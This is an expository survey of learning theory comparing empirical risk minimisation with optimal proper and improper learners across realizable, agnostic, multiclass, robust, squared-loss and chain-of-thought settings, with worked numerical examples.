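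A leave-one-out argument shows that ERM does well when the labels come from a non-decreasing function. If we hide one of n + 1 points, any non-decreasing function that fits the rest has a value there between the labels of the two neighbouring points. The hidden label also lies between them, so the error is at most their difference. These differences add up to at most 2 over all choices of the hidden point. Averaging over the n + 1 choices gives every ERM for this class an expected error of at most 2/(n + 1). The 1/√n rate comes from the uniform-convergence analysis, not from ERM itself.

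## Does the gap remain when no hypothesis fits the data perfectly?

In the agnostic case, where even the best hypothesis in H makes errors, every ERM is optimal up to constants when the guarantee depends only on the VC dimension d, the number of examples n and the failure probability δ. The gap reappears when the guarantee may also depend on L*, the error of the best hypothesis. If L* is small, the excess risk of ERM, and of every other proper learner, is larger than optimal by a factor of √ln(1/L*) on some classes. Improper learners from August and September 2026 avoid this factor on every class.

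### The classical answer

With probability at least 1 − δ, every ERM has an excess risk of at most the order of

√((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

Counting labellings alone would give √(d ln(n/d)/n) for the part of the bound that depends on d. An argument called chaining removes the logarithm, and *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives a short version of it. If two hypotheses agree on most of the sample, the gaps between their training and true errors are nearly the same, so the proof approximates each hypothesis by members of finer and finer finite nets rather than bounding every gap separately. The distance between two hypotheses is the square root of the fraction of sample points where they disagree, and members of net k are about 2^(−k) apart. A theorem of Haussler limits net k to (C·2^k)^(2d) members, where C is a constant, however large n is. Moving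 from one net to the next changes the gap by at most the order of 2^(−k)·√(d(k + 1)/n). Over all k, these changes add up to at most a constant times √(d/n).

No learner can do better in terms of d and n. Suppose H shatters d equally likely points, and each point's label is decided by tossing a coin that favours one side by ε. It takes about 1/ε² tosses to tell which side a coin favours, so a learner needs about d/ε² examples. Predicting with a function outside H doesn't help, because H already allows every labelling of these points.

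In this example, however, the best hypothesis is wrong almost half the time. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 0.01. If the best hypothesis has an error of only 0.01, the classical bound guarantees only an error of at most 0.02, twice the best possible, even before we include its constant.

### Making L* a parameter

A hypothesis with true error L* makes about L*n mistakes on n examples, with a standard deviation of about √(L*n). When L* is small, its training error is therefore a more precise estimate of its true error. Lower bounds by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi from the 1990s take this into account, and Mathiasen and colleagues combine them into one formula. For every learner, proper or improper, some class and distribution give an excess risk of at least the order of

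√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n

with probability at least δ. At L* = 0 this is the optimal realizable rate, and at a constant L* it is the classical agnostic rate. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, compared it with the guarantee for ERM, which is of order

√(L*(d ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n.

For d = 10, L* = 0.01 and n = 100,000, leaving aside constants and the terms in δ, the bounds are:

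| Bound on excess risk | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, for ERM | 0.0100 | none | 0.0100 |
| With L*, for ERM | 0.0021 | 0.0009 | 0.0031 |
| With L*, lower bound for all learners | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |

The first terms of the last two rows differ by a factor of √ln(100), or 2.1. Since these terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n, ERM would need 4.6 times as many examples for its term to match the smaller one.

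### Finding the ten least likely points

Hanneke and colleagues proved that no proper learner can avoid this factor on every class. Their proof uses hypotheses that are each positive on exactly d points out of u, the same kind of class that makes proper learners need a logarithmic factor more data in the realizable case. Every label is negative, so each hypothesis errs only on its d positive points. The points in one set A are slightly less likely than the others, which makes A the best hypothesis. A proper learner has to find A from how often each point appears in the sample.

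For example, let d = 10, u = 1,000 and n = 100,000, and suppose each point in A has probability 0.0008. Points in A appear about 80 times each, and the others about 100 times each, with a standard deviation of 10. About seven of the 990 other points appear 76 times or fewer by chance, so the ten rarest points in the sample include only three or four members of A on average. A learner that outputs these ten points has an excess risk of about 0.0013, compared with an L* of 0.008.

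If A is random, no proper learner can do better on average than to output the ten points that appear least often in the training data. ERM does this, because a hypothesis makes one training error each time one of its ten points appears. Better tie-breaking therefore can't remove the loss.

In general, the d rarest of u equally likely points appear about √((n/u) ln(u/d)) times less often than the average point. A learner can't reliably recognise A if its points fall short of the average by less than this. We can therefore make them less likely by a fraction α of order √(u ln(u/d)/n). Each wrongly chosen point then adds about α/u to the error. If at least half the choices are wrong and u is about d/L*, the excess risk is of order

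dα/u ≈ √(L* d ln(1/L*)/n).

The theorem gives a loss of this order with probability at least 1/16, for every L* between a constant multiple of d ln(n/d)/n and a small constant. The number of points u depends on L*, so the hard class does too. As in the realizable case, the function that is negative everywhere has zero error but lies outside H.

### Pairs of good hypotheses that disagree

The same paper gave the first learner known to beat ERM in the agnostic case. It distinguishes two situations. In the first, all nearly optimal hypotheses agree except on regions of probability below L*/ln(1/L*), so their errors are similar enough for ERM to compare them without the extra factor.

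Otherwise, the learner finds two nearly optimal hypotheses that disagree more often. Wherever they disagree, exactly one is wrong. If both have an error close to L* and they disagree with probability p, both are wrong with probability about L* − p/2. So the best achievable error on the region where they agree is lower than L*. After about ln(1/L*)·ln ln(1/L*) repetitions, this error is below L*/ln(1/L*). The learner then runs ERM once on the examples where every pair agrees and once on the remaining examples.

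This gives the optimal first term, but the second term has an extra factor of ln⁵(n/d), partly because the learner must split its data among the repetitions. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, this factor is about 66,000, so the second term is 6.6 and the guarantee is vacuous. If L* = 0.01 and constants are ignored, the second term stays larger than the first until n is about 10^19. The learner also runs ERM and uses held-out data to choose between the two results, so it is never much worse than ERM.

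Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, removed the logarithms for very small L*. Their learner combines several ERMs and has an error of at most 2.1·L* plus terms of the optimal order. When L* is of order d/n, which is 0.0001 in the example, the additional 1.1·L* only changes the constant in the second optimal term. When L* is 0.01, the additional error can be 0.011, more than three times the 0.0031 in the table for ERM. They left open whether the factor of 2.1 could be reduced to 1.

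### Directing the edges of the whole cube

Mathiasen and colleagues reduced it to 1 in August 2026 and matched the lower bound for every L*. Their learner extends the one-inclusion graph algorithm. The true labelling can now be any of the 2^m labellings of m points, so the graph contains all of them, not only those that H allows. These labellings form the corners of an m-dimensional cube. The number of leave-one-out mistakes still equals the number of arrows that leave the true labelling.

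The number of arrows leaving a corner can't be small everywhere, since the cube has m/2 edges per corner. But it only has to be close to ρ, the number of mistakes that the best hypothesis makes on the m points. If H allows only 000 on three points, we can point every arrow towards the labelling with fewer 1s, and exactly ρ arrows leave each corner. If H allows 000 and 111, ρ is 0 at these two corners and 1 at the other six, so it adds up to 6. The cube has 12 edges, so however we direct them, there are 6 more outgoing arrows than this total. The proof has to limit the excess at every corner.

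In 1999 Long directed the cube's edges so that at most order ρ + d arrows left any corner, but the edge count in that proof multiplies ρ by 15. To reduce this factor to 1, Mathiasen and colleagues use a random restriction. They select each point with probability 1/2 and let h be a hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the selected points. If a point x is not selected, two labellings that differ only at x lead to the same h, which is wrong at x for exactly one of them. They weight each end of the edge between these labellings by the probability that h is wrong at x under that end's labelling, over all random selections that leave out x. The two weights add up to 1, so they divide the edge between its ends.

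At any one labelling, the weights add up to twice the average number of mistakes that h makes on unselected points. On the selected points, h makes at most ρ/2 mistakes on average, because the best hypothesis for all m points makes that many. The difference between the two halves is due to overfitting, which the VC dimension limits. The weights at each labelling therefore add up to at most

ρ + 60√(dm).

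This already gives the classical rate of √(d/m). For a bound that improves with small ρ, the proof uses the fact that the same weights satisfy this inequality for every subset of the points, with the size of the subset in place of m. Take any group of labellings and suppose, for simplicity, that they all have the same ρ and that each has k edges to others in the group. The group then has k/2 edges per labelling, and the inequality limits this to ρ + 60√(dk). This is possible only if k is at most of order ρ + d, so the overfitting term is at most of order √(dρ) + d. As in the realizable case, Hall's theorem turns this limit on every group into directions for the arrows. At most

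ρ + 120√(dρ) + 7,202d

arrows leave any labelling.

To get a high-probability guarantee, the learner combines rules trained on growing parts of the sample, as in the realizable case. A majority vote can double the rules' average error, which here could turn L* into 2L*. The learner instead averages the rules' predictions into a score between 0 and 1, treated as the probability of predicting label 1. The error of this random prediction is exactly the average error of the rules.

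The last step turns the score into a fixed classifier that predicts 1 wherever the score reaches some threshold. If we drew the threshold uniformly between 0 and 1, we would predict 1 at each point with probability equal to its score. The average error over thresholds therefore equals the error of this random prediction, so at least one threshold does no worse. The learner picks the threshold with the fewest mistakes on held-out data, about a third of the sample. This is ERM on a class of nested sets, which is simple enough that the step adds no logarithm to the bound.

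With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most

2·10^8 · (√(L*(d + ln(48/δ))/n) + (d + ln(48/δ))/n).

For d = 10 and L* = δ = 0.01, the resulting bound on the total error falls below 1 only after about 7.5·10^15 examples, so the theorem establishes the order of the optimal rate but gives no usable sample size. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol helped work out special cases, including classes of VC dimension 1 and axis-parallel rectangles. These cases led Mathiasen and colleagues to the general random-restriction argument.

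A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtained the same rate without a graph. As in their realizable learner, ERMs trained on all subsets of the sample vote on each point. The agnostic learner averages the share of votes for label 1 over growing parts of the sample and uses held-out data to choose a threshold, instead of taking the majority. The ERMs can break ties in any fixed way.

### Restrictions on the labels

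The lower bound for proper learners uses a distribution whose best possible classifier lies outside H. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, assume instead that H contains the best possible classifier, and that points whose labels are close to a coin toss are rare. More precisely, the probability that a point's chance of having label 1 is within t of 1/2 is at most of order t^(α/(1−α)), for some α between 0 and 1. They proved that the optimal excess risk for large n is of order

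((d + ln(1/δ))/n)^(1/(2−α)),

and that a proper learner achieves it. It divides the domain into regions with different noise levels and outputs a member of H that meets an error limit in each. The known guarantee for ERM has an extra factor of ln(n/d) on d, but that is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that ERM is worse.

A different restriction is that every point has a fixed label, although the labelling function needn't be in H. If a training point appears again, the learner then knows its label and can ignore what H predicts there. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, combine this memorisation with ERM, which supplies the predictions at all other points. Let the diameter K of H be the largest number of points at which two hypotheses differ. For finite K, and ln(1/δ) up to K, their learner needs about

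(K^(1/3)·d^(2/3) + K^(1/3)·ln(1/δ)^(2/3) + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples, up to logarithmic factors. For every d and every large enough K, some class requires this many.

With d = 10, K = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this is about 4,600 examples, ignoring δ, constants and logarithms. The classical ERM bound, d/ε², and the K/ε bound that Ben-David and Urner proved in 2014 for memorisation alone both give 100,000.

A case with two hypotheses shows where the cube root comes from. Suppose they disagree at 1,000 equally likely points, and the first is right at 550 of them and the second at 450. If the sample contains 100 of these points, the first hypothesis is right at 10 more of them than the second on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, so ERM picks the second about one time in seven. The second hypothesis is then wrong at about 495 of the 900 unseen points, while the first is wrong at 450 of all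 1,000. The learner therefore does worse than the best hypothesis by 45 points, each with a probability of about 0.1/n. The excess risk is about 4.5/n, the same order as K^(1/3)/n.

If the points were more likely and the sample contained 500 of them, the second hypothesis would be wrong at only 275 of the rest. The learner would have a lower error than the best hypothesis even if it chose the wrong one. If the points were much less likely, they would have too little probability to matter. The hardest case is in between, when the sample contains about K^(2/3) of the K points. With an infinite diameter, memorisation no longer removes the 1/ε² rate, because a distribution can spread its probability over so many points that the sample misses nearly all of them.

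### Corrupted training data

The results so far judge a learner on the same distribution that produced its training data. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, studies what happens when an adversary corrupts a fraction η of the training data and the learner must predict the original, clean labels, which some member of H fits perfectly. ERM then has the lowest possible worst-case error among learners that output a fixed classifier. Learners whose output may toss a coin at each point can do better. For η = 10%, the limits as the sample grows are:

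| What the adversary does | Fixed output (ERM) | Randomised output |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces examples picked at random | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Chooses which examples to replace | 20% | 15% |
| Chooses which labels to flip | 20% | 10% |

To see why a coin toss helps, suppose two possible targets differ at only one point, which has probability 20%. The adversary can make the sample look the same for both targets by flipping half the labels at that point. Any fixed prediction there has an error of 20% for one of the targets, whereas a coin toss has an error of 10% for both. More data doesn't close this gap, so it is a gap in achievable error, not in sample complexity. If we instead measured error against the corrupted labels, ERM would achieve the optimal 10%.

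Blanc shows that for each type of corruption, there is a class H of VC dimension 1 for which no random choice among members of H reaches the optimal error, even with unlimited data. The optimal learners choose at random among majority votes of several members of H. For the first two types of corruption, votes of at most seven members are enough, and the learner needs O(d/ε²) examples to come within ε of the limit. When no single point has a substantial probability, making the random choice once for each point and keeping the result gives a fixed classifier with nearly the same error.

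## How large can the gap become when there are many labels?

With more than two labels, the gap has no upper limit. On one class, a well-chosen ERM needs ln(1/δ)/ε examples, while the number a badly chosen one needs grows with the size of the domain. No proper learner can learn a variant of this class, although an improper rule learns it easily.

### Labels that name the hypothesis

Daniely and colleagues built the first example. Its domain is a finite set X of points, and it has one label for every subset of X, plus an extra label *. For each subset A, the hypothesis h_A labels every point in A with "A" and every other point with *. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz later named this the first Cantor class, after Georg Cantor's theorem that a set has more subsets than elements.

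One example with a label other than * identifies the target. If all the labels in the sample are *, the sample rules out only the sets that contain a sampled point. A good ERM then outputs the hypothesis for the empty set, which labels every point *. This ERM always outputs either that hypothesis or the target, so its error can exceed ε only if A has probability above ε and the sample misses A. The chance of this is at most (1 − ε)^m, so ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is 461 examples, however large X is.

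A bad ERM outputs the largest set it can, which is the set of all points it has not seen. Suppose X has 1,000 points, the target labels every point *, and the learner gets 500 examples drawn uniformly at random. About 606 points are then unseen, so the bad ERM has an error of about 61%, while the good ERM has none. The bad ERM needs even more examples when the distribution is uneven. If one point has probability 0.98 and the other 999 share the rest equally, the bad ERM's average error falls to 1% only after about 34,600 examples.

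The construction also works on an infinite domain, with a label for every finite set and for every set that leaves out only finitely many points. The good ERM still needs only ln(1/δ)/ε examples. No sample size is enough for the bad ERM, because for any size, some distribution spreads its probability over so many points that the sample misses nearly all of them.

A gap this large can't occur with two labels. If an ERM could mark any set of unseen points as positive, H would shatter the whole domain, and no learner could do well. In the Cantor class, the labels help the good learner by identifying the target, but they don't restrict the bad learner's predictions on unseen points.

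### Sets of a fixed size

Better tie-breaking solves the problem in the full Cantor class because the class includes the hypothesis for the empty set. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz removed that hypothesis by keeping only the sets A that contain exactly half the points. The binary case used the same method, with subsets of exactly 10 points, but here the resulting gap in data requirements is far larger than a logarithmic factor.

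Suppose A is a random set of 500 out of 1,000 points, and examples are drawn uniformly from the 500 points outside A, so every label is *. After 500 examples, about 184 of the points outside A are still unseen, along with all of A. As in the binary case, a proper learner can't tell these two groups apart. On average, at least 134 of the 500 points it picks as its guess for A therefore lie outside A, which gives an average error of at least about 27%. The improper rule that answers * everywhere until it sees another label has no error here, and its guarantee of 461 examples still holds for every target and distribution.

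Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that for d points, every proper learner needs at least d/(128ε) examples, even to succeed half the time. They then combined such classes, one for every even d, on separate sets of points, with each hypothesis outputting * outside its own set. A label other than * still identifies the target, so the improper rule learns the combined class from ln(1/δ)/ε examples. No proper learner can learn the combined class, because whatever the sample size, it fails on some much larger set.

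### Three ways to generalise the VC dimension

The number of examples the worst ERM needs depends on where hypotheses can be wrong. The graph dimension of H is the size of the largest set of points with a reference labelling such that, for every subset of these points, some hypothesis agrees with the reference on exactly that subset. In the Cantor class, we can use * as the reference label for every point. Each h_A agrees with this labelling exactly outside A, so the graph dimension is the number of points in X. Daniely and colleagues proved that when the graph dimension d_G is at least 2, the worst ERM needs at least order (d_G + ln(1/δ))/ε examples and at most order (d_G ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

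The Natarajan dimension, d_N, is stricter. It is the size of the largest set of points for which we can choose two different labels at each point such that H produces every combination of these choices. Learning H on such a set includes the binary problem with all labellings allowed, so every learner needs at least order (d_N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. The Cantor class has d_N = 1. At least one of any two labels at a point is the name of a set, and only one hypothesis uses that name. Choosing that label therefore fixes the labels of all other points, so H cannot produce every combination on two points.

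With k labels, d_G is at most 4.67·log₂(k) times d_N. The choice of ERM can therefore change the sample complexity by at most a factor of order log k, apart from the usual ln(1/ε). The 1,000-point Cantor class has 2^1000 + 1 labels, so its ratio of 1,000 is within a factor of five of this bound. Daniely and colleagues showed that the Natarajan dimension determines, up to logarithmic factors, the sample complexity of any ERM that predicts only labels it has seen in the sample. This holds for every ERM if renaming the labels leaves H unchanged. They conjectured that some learner achieves this sample complexity on every class.

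The conjecture was wrong, and a small example suggests why. Let H consist of six labellings of two points, with labels 1, 2 and 3:

11, 12, 22, 23, 33, 31.

Here d_N is 1, because for any two labels of the first point and any two of the second, H realises at most three of the four combinations. But when a learner is given the label of either point, two labels remain possible for the other, as they would if H shattered the two points.

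The DS dimension, named after Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, is the size of the largest set of points on which H contains a pseudo-cube. A pseudo-cube is a finite, non-empty set of labellings where, for each labelling and each point, another labelling in the set differs only at that point. The six labellings form a pseudo-cube, so their DS dimension is 2.

| Dimension | Cantor class on 1,000 points | The six labellings | What it determines |
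|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan | 1 | 1 | The 1/ε² term in the agnostic case |
| DS | 1 | 2 | The best learner in the realizable case |
| Graph | 1,000 | 2 | The worst ERM |

The DS dimension always lies between the other two, and with two labels all three equal the VC dimension.

### Edges that join many labellings

The one-inclusion graph algorithm extends to many labels. If we hide one point, all the labellings that agree on the other points form an edge. An edge can now join more than two labellings, so the graph becomes a hypergraph. The algorithm directs each edge to one of its labellings and predicts the hidden label from that labelling. Each edge that contains the true labelling but is directed to another one again adds one leave-one-out mistake.

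In the Cantor class, we can point every edge that contains the all-* labelling towards that labelling. If A contains exactly one of the sample points, the resulting rule errs only when that point is hidden. If A contains more, the remaining labels always reveal A, so the rule makes no mistakes. At most one arrow therefore leaves any labelling. The bad ERM points all these edges the other way, so with n sample points, n arrows leave the all-* labelling.

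Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proved that the best choice of directions has a leave-one-out error within a factor of 2 of the lowest possible, however many labels there are. Let μ be the highest average number of edges per labelling in any finite subset of the labellings of n points. Every such subset contains a labelling with at most μ edges. We can choose directions by removing that labelling, pointing its edges at other labellings, and repeating this with the ones that remain. At most μ arrows then leave any labelling, so the leave-one-out error is at most μ/n.

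The lower bound comes from picking the true labelling at random from the subset with the highest average and hiding a random point. With probability μ/n, the true labelling shares an edge at that point with others in the subset. Any learner then has at least two equally likely labels to choose from and errs at least half the time, so its overall error is at least μ/(2n). An earlier analysis had lost a factor of log k. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) likewise notes that the algorithm's expected error is within a constant factor of any other learner's.

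### From the DS dimension to a number of examples

μ can change with n, so it doesn't give a single number for each class. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured in 2014 that μ never exceeds a constant times the DS dimension, but could prove this only with an extra factor of log k. In 2022, Brukhim and co-authors used a different approach to prove that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. According to *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), their learner combines the one-inclusion graph with sample compression and list learning, in which a learner first outputs a short list of candidate labels. The number of examples it needs grows like d_DS^1.5/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where d_DS is the DS dimension.

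*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) proved the conjecture and removed the extra √d_DS. Its learner uses the same vote over growing samples as in the binary case, with the hypergraph in place of the graph. It needs order (d_DS + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, with the same constants as in the binary case. This matches the known lower bound up to a constant, even with infinitely many labels.

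*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* contains a short version of the key step. Let V be a finite set of labellings of n points, with DS dimension at most d. An edge with k members has k − 1 arrows, one from each member except the one the edge points to. If Vᵢ is the set of distinct labellings left after we delete point i, the total number of arrows is the sum of |V| − |Vᵢ| over all points.

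Now consider all functions from V to {0, 1}, with addition modulo 2. They form a vector space of dimension |V|. Suppose every such function is a sum of functions that each depend on the labels of at most d points. Then we can choose a basis of |V| functions of this simple kind. The functions that ignore point i form a space of dimension |Vᵢ|, so at least |V| − |Vᵢ| basis functions must depend on point i. Each depends on at most d points, so adding up over i gives

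Σ (|V| − |Vᵢ|) ≤ d|V|.

Therefore, on average, at most d arrows leave each labelling. The same bound holds for every subset of V. As in the binary case, this lets us direct the edges so that at most d arrows leave any single labelling.

We still need to show that the simple functions are enough. Suppose they are not. Then linear algebra gives a non-empty set W of labellings in which every pattern of labels on d or fewer points occurs an even number of times. On all n points, each pattern in W occurs once. So there is a smallest set of points on which some pattern occurs an odd number of times, and it has more than d points. If we delete any one of these points, all counts become even, so every pattern with an odd count must share its edge with another such pattern. These patterns therefore form a pseudo-cube on more than d points, which contradicts the assumption.

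The Natarajan dimension matters again in the agnostic case. By combining the realizable result with the bounds in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, Pabbaraju obtained an optimal number of examples of order

d_DS/ε + (d_N + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. At small ε the second term dominates, so two classes with very different DS dimensions can need similar amounts of noisy data.

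### Linear classifiers with many labels

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz found the same gap between ERMs for linear classifiers, which are arguably a less artificial example than the Cantor class. A fixed map Ψ turns each pair of a point x and a label y into a vector of d numbers. The learner picks a weight vector w, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score ⟨w, Ψ(x, y)⟩. A good ERM needs O((d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε) examples for every Ψ. With k labels, a bad ERM needs at least order (d log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples for some Ψ.

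The good ERM outputs the shortest vector in the convex hull of all the differences between the vector of a correct label and the vector of a wrong one. At most d examples determine this vector, so the rule is a sample compression scheme. It is also efficient to compute, unlike the one-inclusion algorithm in general.

The proof of the lower bound embeds a Cantor class in three dimensions. Each subset A gets its own direction, and these directions are evenly spaced around a horizontal circle. Ψ(x, A) is the unit vector in A's direction if x belongs to A, and zero otherwise. Ψ(x, *) is a vertical vector slightly shorter than 1. If w is the sum of B's direction and a vertical unit vector, label B scores 1 at the points of B, and * scores slightly less. Every other set scores less than *. The classifier therefore outputs B on the points of B and * elsewhere, as h_B does. With 20 points there are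 about a million labels, and the graph dimension is at least 20 although w has only three coordinates.

This example relies on scores that differ by less than 2·10^(−11), which no practical system would depend on. But the gap remains even when the correct label must win by a margin. Suppose every Ψ(x, y) has length at most 1, the correct score must exceed all others by at least 1, and the squared length of w is at most R. The perceptron, a classical algorithm that changes w only after a mistake, makes O(R) mistakes on any sequence of examples that such a w fits. If it goes through the sample repeatedly, it eventually completes a pass without mistakes, and its earlier mistakes determine the final classifier. This again gives a compression scheme, and a bound of O((R log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε) on the number of examples needed. Not every ERM achieves the perceptron's guarantee, which settles a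 question Collins asked in 2005. For some Ψ, a bad ERM needs order R log k/ε examples.

A similar gap appears in a model for reading words from images, where the label is a whole word of t letters. The lower bound for the worst ERM has a factor of log t that is absent for the good ERM. In 2014, the best known upper bound for all ERMs had a factor of t instead. All of these lower bounds concern ERMs designed to fail, so they don't show that the ERMs people use for such problems need more data than necessary.

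### What votes can't repair

In binary classification, a vote among three consistent learners is optimal however badly they break ties. Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2024) showed in *Understanding Aggregations of Proper Learners in Multiclass Classification* that, with many labels, bagging and Hanneke's vote need O((d_G + ln(1/δ))/ε) examples, which removes the factor of ln(1/ε) from the bound for ERM. The proof replaces each hypothesis h with a binary function of the pair (x, y) that indicates whether h(x) = y. These functions have VC dimension d_G, and the vote is right wherever more than half of the voters are right.

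The dependence on d_G remains, however. Take the Cantor class on 1,000 points, with 500 uniform examples labelled *. The bad ERM, run on any part of the sample, gives a label other than * to every point outside that part, including all 606 points that the whole sample missed. Every voter is therefore wrong at these points, and the vote's error is at least 60.6%, however many voters there are. Asilis and colleagues proved a general version of this for classes with DS dimension 1 and any graph dimension d_G. For some ERM, any vote among its runs on parts of the sample needs at least order (d_G + ln(1/δ))/ε examples.

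Choosing the voters more carefully doesn't always help. The same paper constructs a class of DS dimension 1 that no combination of a bounded number of proper learners can learn, even to an average error below 1/2. A combination here means any rule that outputs, at each point, a label that at least one of its hypotheses gives there.

The construction uses sets A that contain nearly every point in a block. Suppose A leaves out just 1,000 points from a block of a million, and examples are drawn uniformly from those 1,000, so that all labels are *. Each hypothesis for this block answers * at only 1,000 points, so ten of them together can answer * at no more than 10,000, or 1% of the block. After 100 examples, a learner that combines ten hypotheses can cover the points it has seen, but for a random A it covers only about nine of the others on average, so its error is about 89%. For any larger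 number of hypotheses and examples, a large enough block makes such a learner fail in the same way. A rule that answers * on the whole block makes no errors, but no small collection of hypotheses contains the answers needed to build it. The one-inclusion algorithm is not limited to the answers of a small collection, and neither are learners based on a form of local regularisation, where the preference among hypotheses depends on the test point.

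### Learning to write out every step

Text generation is a natural problem with a huge number of labels. A model starts from a prompt and repeatedly applies the same rule to choose the next token, a word or part of a word, until it stops. If the training data include every generated token and one wrong token makes the whole output wrong, each possible output is a separate label.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* proved in July 2026 that O((d_DS + log(1/δ))/ε) examples are enough, however long the outputs are. Here d_DS is the DS dimension of the class of next-token rules. The theorem assumes that some rule in the class produces every training output exactly.

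The proof uses pseudo-cubes with an additional parity condition, like the one built from odd patterns above, because generating whole outputs can raise the DS dimension, in one example from 2 to at least 3. The possible outputs for each prompt form a tree that branches wherever the next token differs. Given such a pseudo-cube of complete outputs on several prompts, the proof finds one branching point in each tree where the next tokens form a pseudo-cube of the same kind. So the largest of these pseudo-cubes doesn't grow with the length of the output, and the counting argument for arrows uses only their size.

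An earlier guarantee for learners that pick a next-token rule consistent with the training outputs had a factor of log T, where T is the maximum length. The July paper showed that an ERM that picks uniformly from the version space can need order d log T/ε examples. It uses a special case in which the prompt is a list of items and the output is a list of their labels, each 0 or 1. The items come in d blocks, and each hypothesis gives the label 1 to at most one item per block. The target gives every item the label 0.

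Within a block, each item has a binary code of q digits, where q is about log₂(T). For each digit, one list contains all items whose code has a 1 in that position. When the learner sees this list labelled 0, it can rule out half of the remaining items. About half of the remaining items in the block are on any list the learner hasn't seen, so a randomly chosen hypothesis gets that list wrong with probability close to 1/2. The learner therefore has to see most of the q lists in every block.

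For d = 10 and lists of up to a million items, q is 19 and there are 190 such lists. If they share a total probability of 5%, the random ERM still has an average error of about 1% after 3,400 examples. The smallest-set ERM has the same guarantee as in the binary case, an expected error below 1% after 368 examples, however long the lists are.

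## Does the gap also appear with squared loss and in convex optimisation?

The gap appears in both settings. With squared loss and only two candidate functions, any rule that must pick one of them can have excess risk of order 1/√n after n examples, while a rule that may mix them achieves order 1/n. In stochastic convex optimisation, where the learner picks a vector, simple rules need about 1/ε² examples in any number of dimensions, but ERM may need a number proportional to the dimension. On some problems, every ERM rule needs that many.

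### Two constants and a nearly fair coin

Under squared loss, predicting the number c when the label is y costs (y − c)². Suppose the label Y is 1 or −1, with mean μ, and the learner has two candidates: f always predicts 1, and g always predicts −1. The expected loss of a constant prediction c is

E(Y − c)² = (1 − μ²) + (c − μ)²,

which is 2 − 2μ for f and 2 + 2μ for g.

Let μ be either 0.01 or −0.01, and let n be 10,000. The better candidate has a risk of 1.98 and the other 2.02. ERM picks f if the sample has more 1s than −1s. The sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the wrong sign about 16% of the time. Each wrong choice adds 0.04 to the risk, so the average excess risk is about 0.0063. No other way of picking f or g does better on average over the two values of μ. For general n, setting μ to ±1/√n gives an excess risk of about 0.63/√n.

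Now let the learner predict the sample mean, which is a mixture of f and g weighted by the shares of 1s and −1s in the sample. Its expected risk is (1 − μ²) + (1 − μ²)/n. Both candidates have a risk of at least 1 − μ², so the expected excess risk is at most 1/n for every μ. At μ = 0.01 the excess risk is far below this bound, because the mixture's risk is about 1.00, roughly half that of the better candidate.

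### Why curvature makes mixing pay

For any two functions f and g and any weight λ between 0 and 1, the risk R of the mixture satisfies

R(λf + (1 − λ)g) = λR(f) + (1 − λ)R(g) − λ(1 − λ)·D²,

where D is the root mean square difference between their predictions. *Hyper-sparse optimal aggregation* (2009) uses the same identity for the training loss. An equal mixture therefore has a risk D²/4 below the average of the two. In the coin example D is 2, so the gain is 1.

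This gain is largest when a wrong choice is most costly. The noise in comparing the training losses of f and g is proportional to D, so ERM may confuse them when their risks differ by up to about CD/√n, for some constant C. With a gap of that size, the equal mixture has an excess risk of at most

CD/(2√n) − D²/4 ≤ C²/(4n).

The second term outweighs the first when the candidates are far apart, and choosing the wrong candidate adds little risk when they are close. For example, candidates that always predict 0.01 and −0.01 differ in risk by only 0.0004 in the coin example, so ERM's average excess risk is about 0.00006, which is already of order 1/n.

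Mixing doesn't help when the loss has no curvature. The absolute loss |Y − c| equals 1 − cY for predictions between −1 and 1, so its expected value is 1 − cμ, a straight line in c. The risk of a mixture is therefore the average of the risks of its parts, and every learner has an excess risk of order 1/√n on the coin example. Lecué (2007), in *Suboptimality of Penalized Empirical Risk Minimization in Classification*, studied a continuous scale of losses that differ in how convex they are. For M candidates, the best possible rate is either √(ln M/n) or ln M/n, depending on the loss. When the loss is somewhat more than convex, ERM over binary classifiers is suboptimal, even with an added penalty.

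### Many candidates

With M candidates, ERM chooses by comparing M noisy averages. Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by mirror averaging*, proved that every rule that picks one candidate can have an excess risk of order √(ln M/n) under squared loss, while a mixture achieves order ln M/n on average. For M = 1,000 and n = 10,000, these are 0.026 and 0.0007, ignoring constants. In their lower-bound example, each candidate has a risk of about 1/2, but the equal mixture of all M, which uses no data, has a risk of about 1/(2M).

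The lower bound also applies to cross-validation, the usual practice of testing several fitted models on held-out data and keeping the best. Audibert drew this conclusion in *Progressive mixture rules are deviation suboptimal*, but noted that it doesn't apply to the classification loss, which counts mistakes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) still gives √(ln M/n) as the limit for any rule that selects from the candidates.

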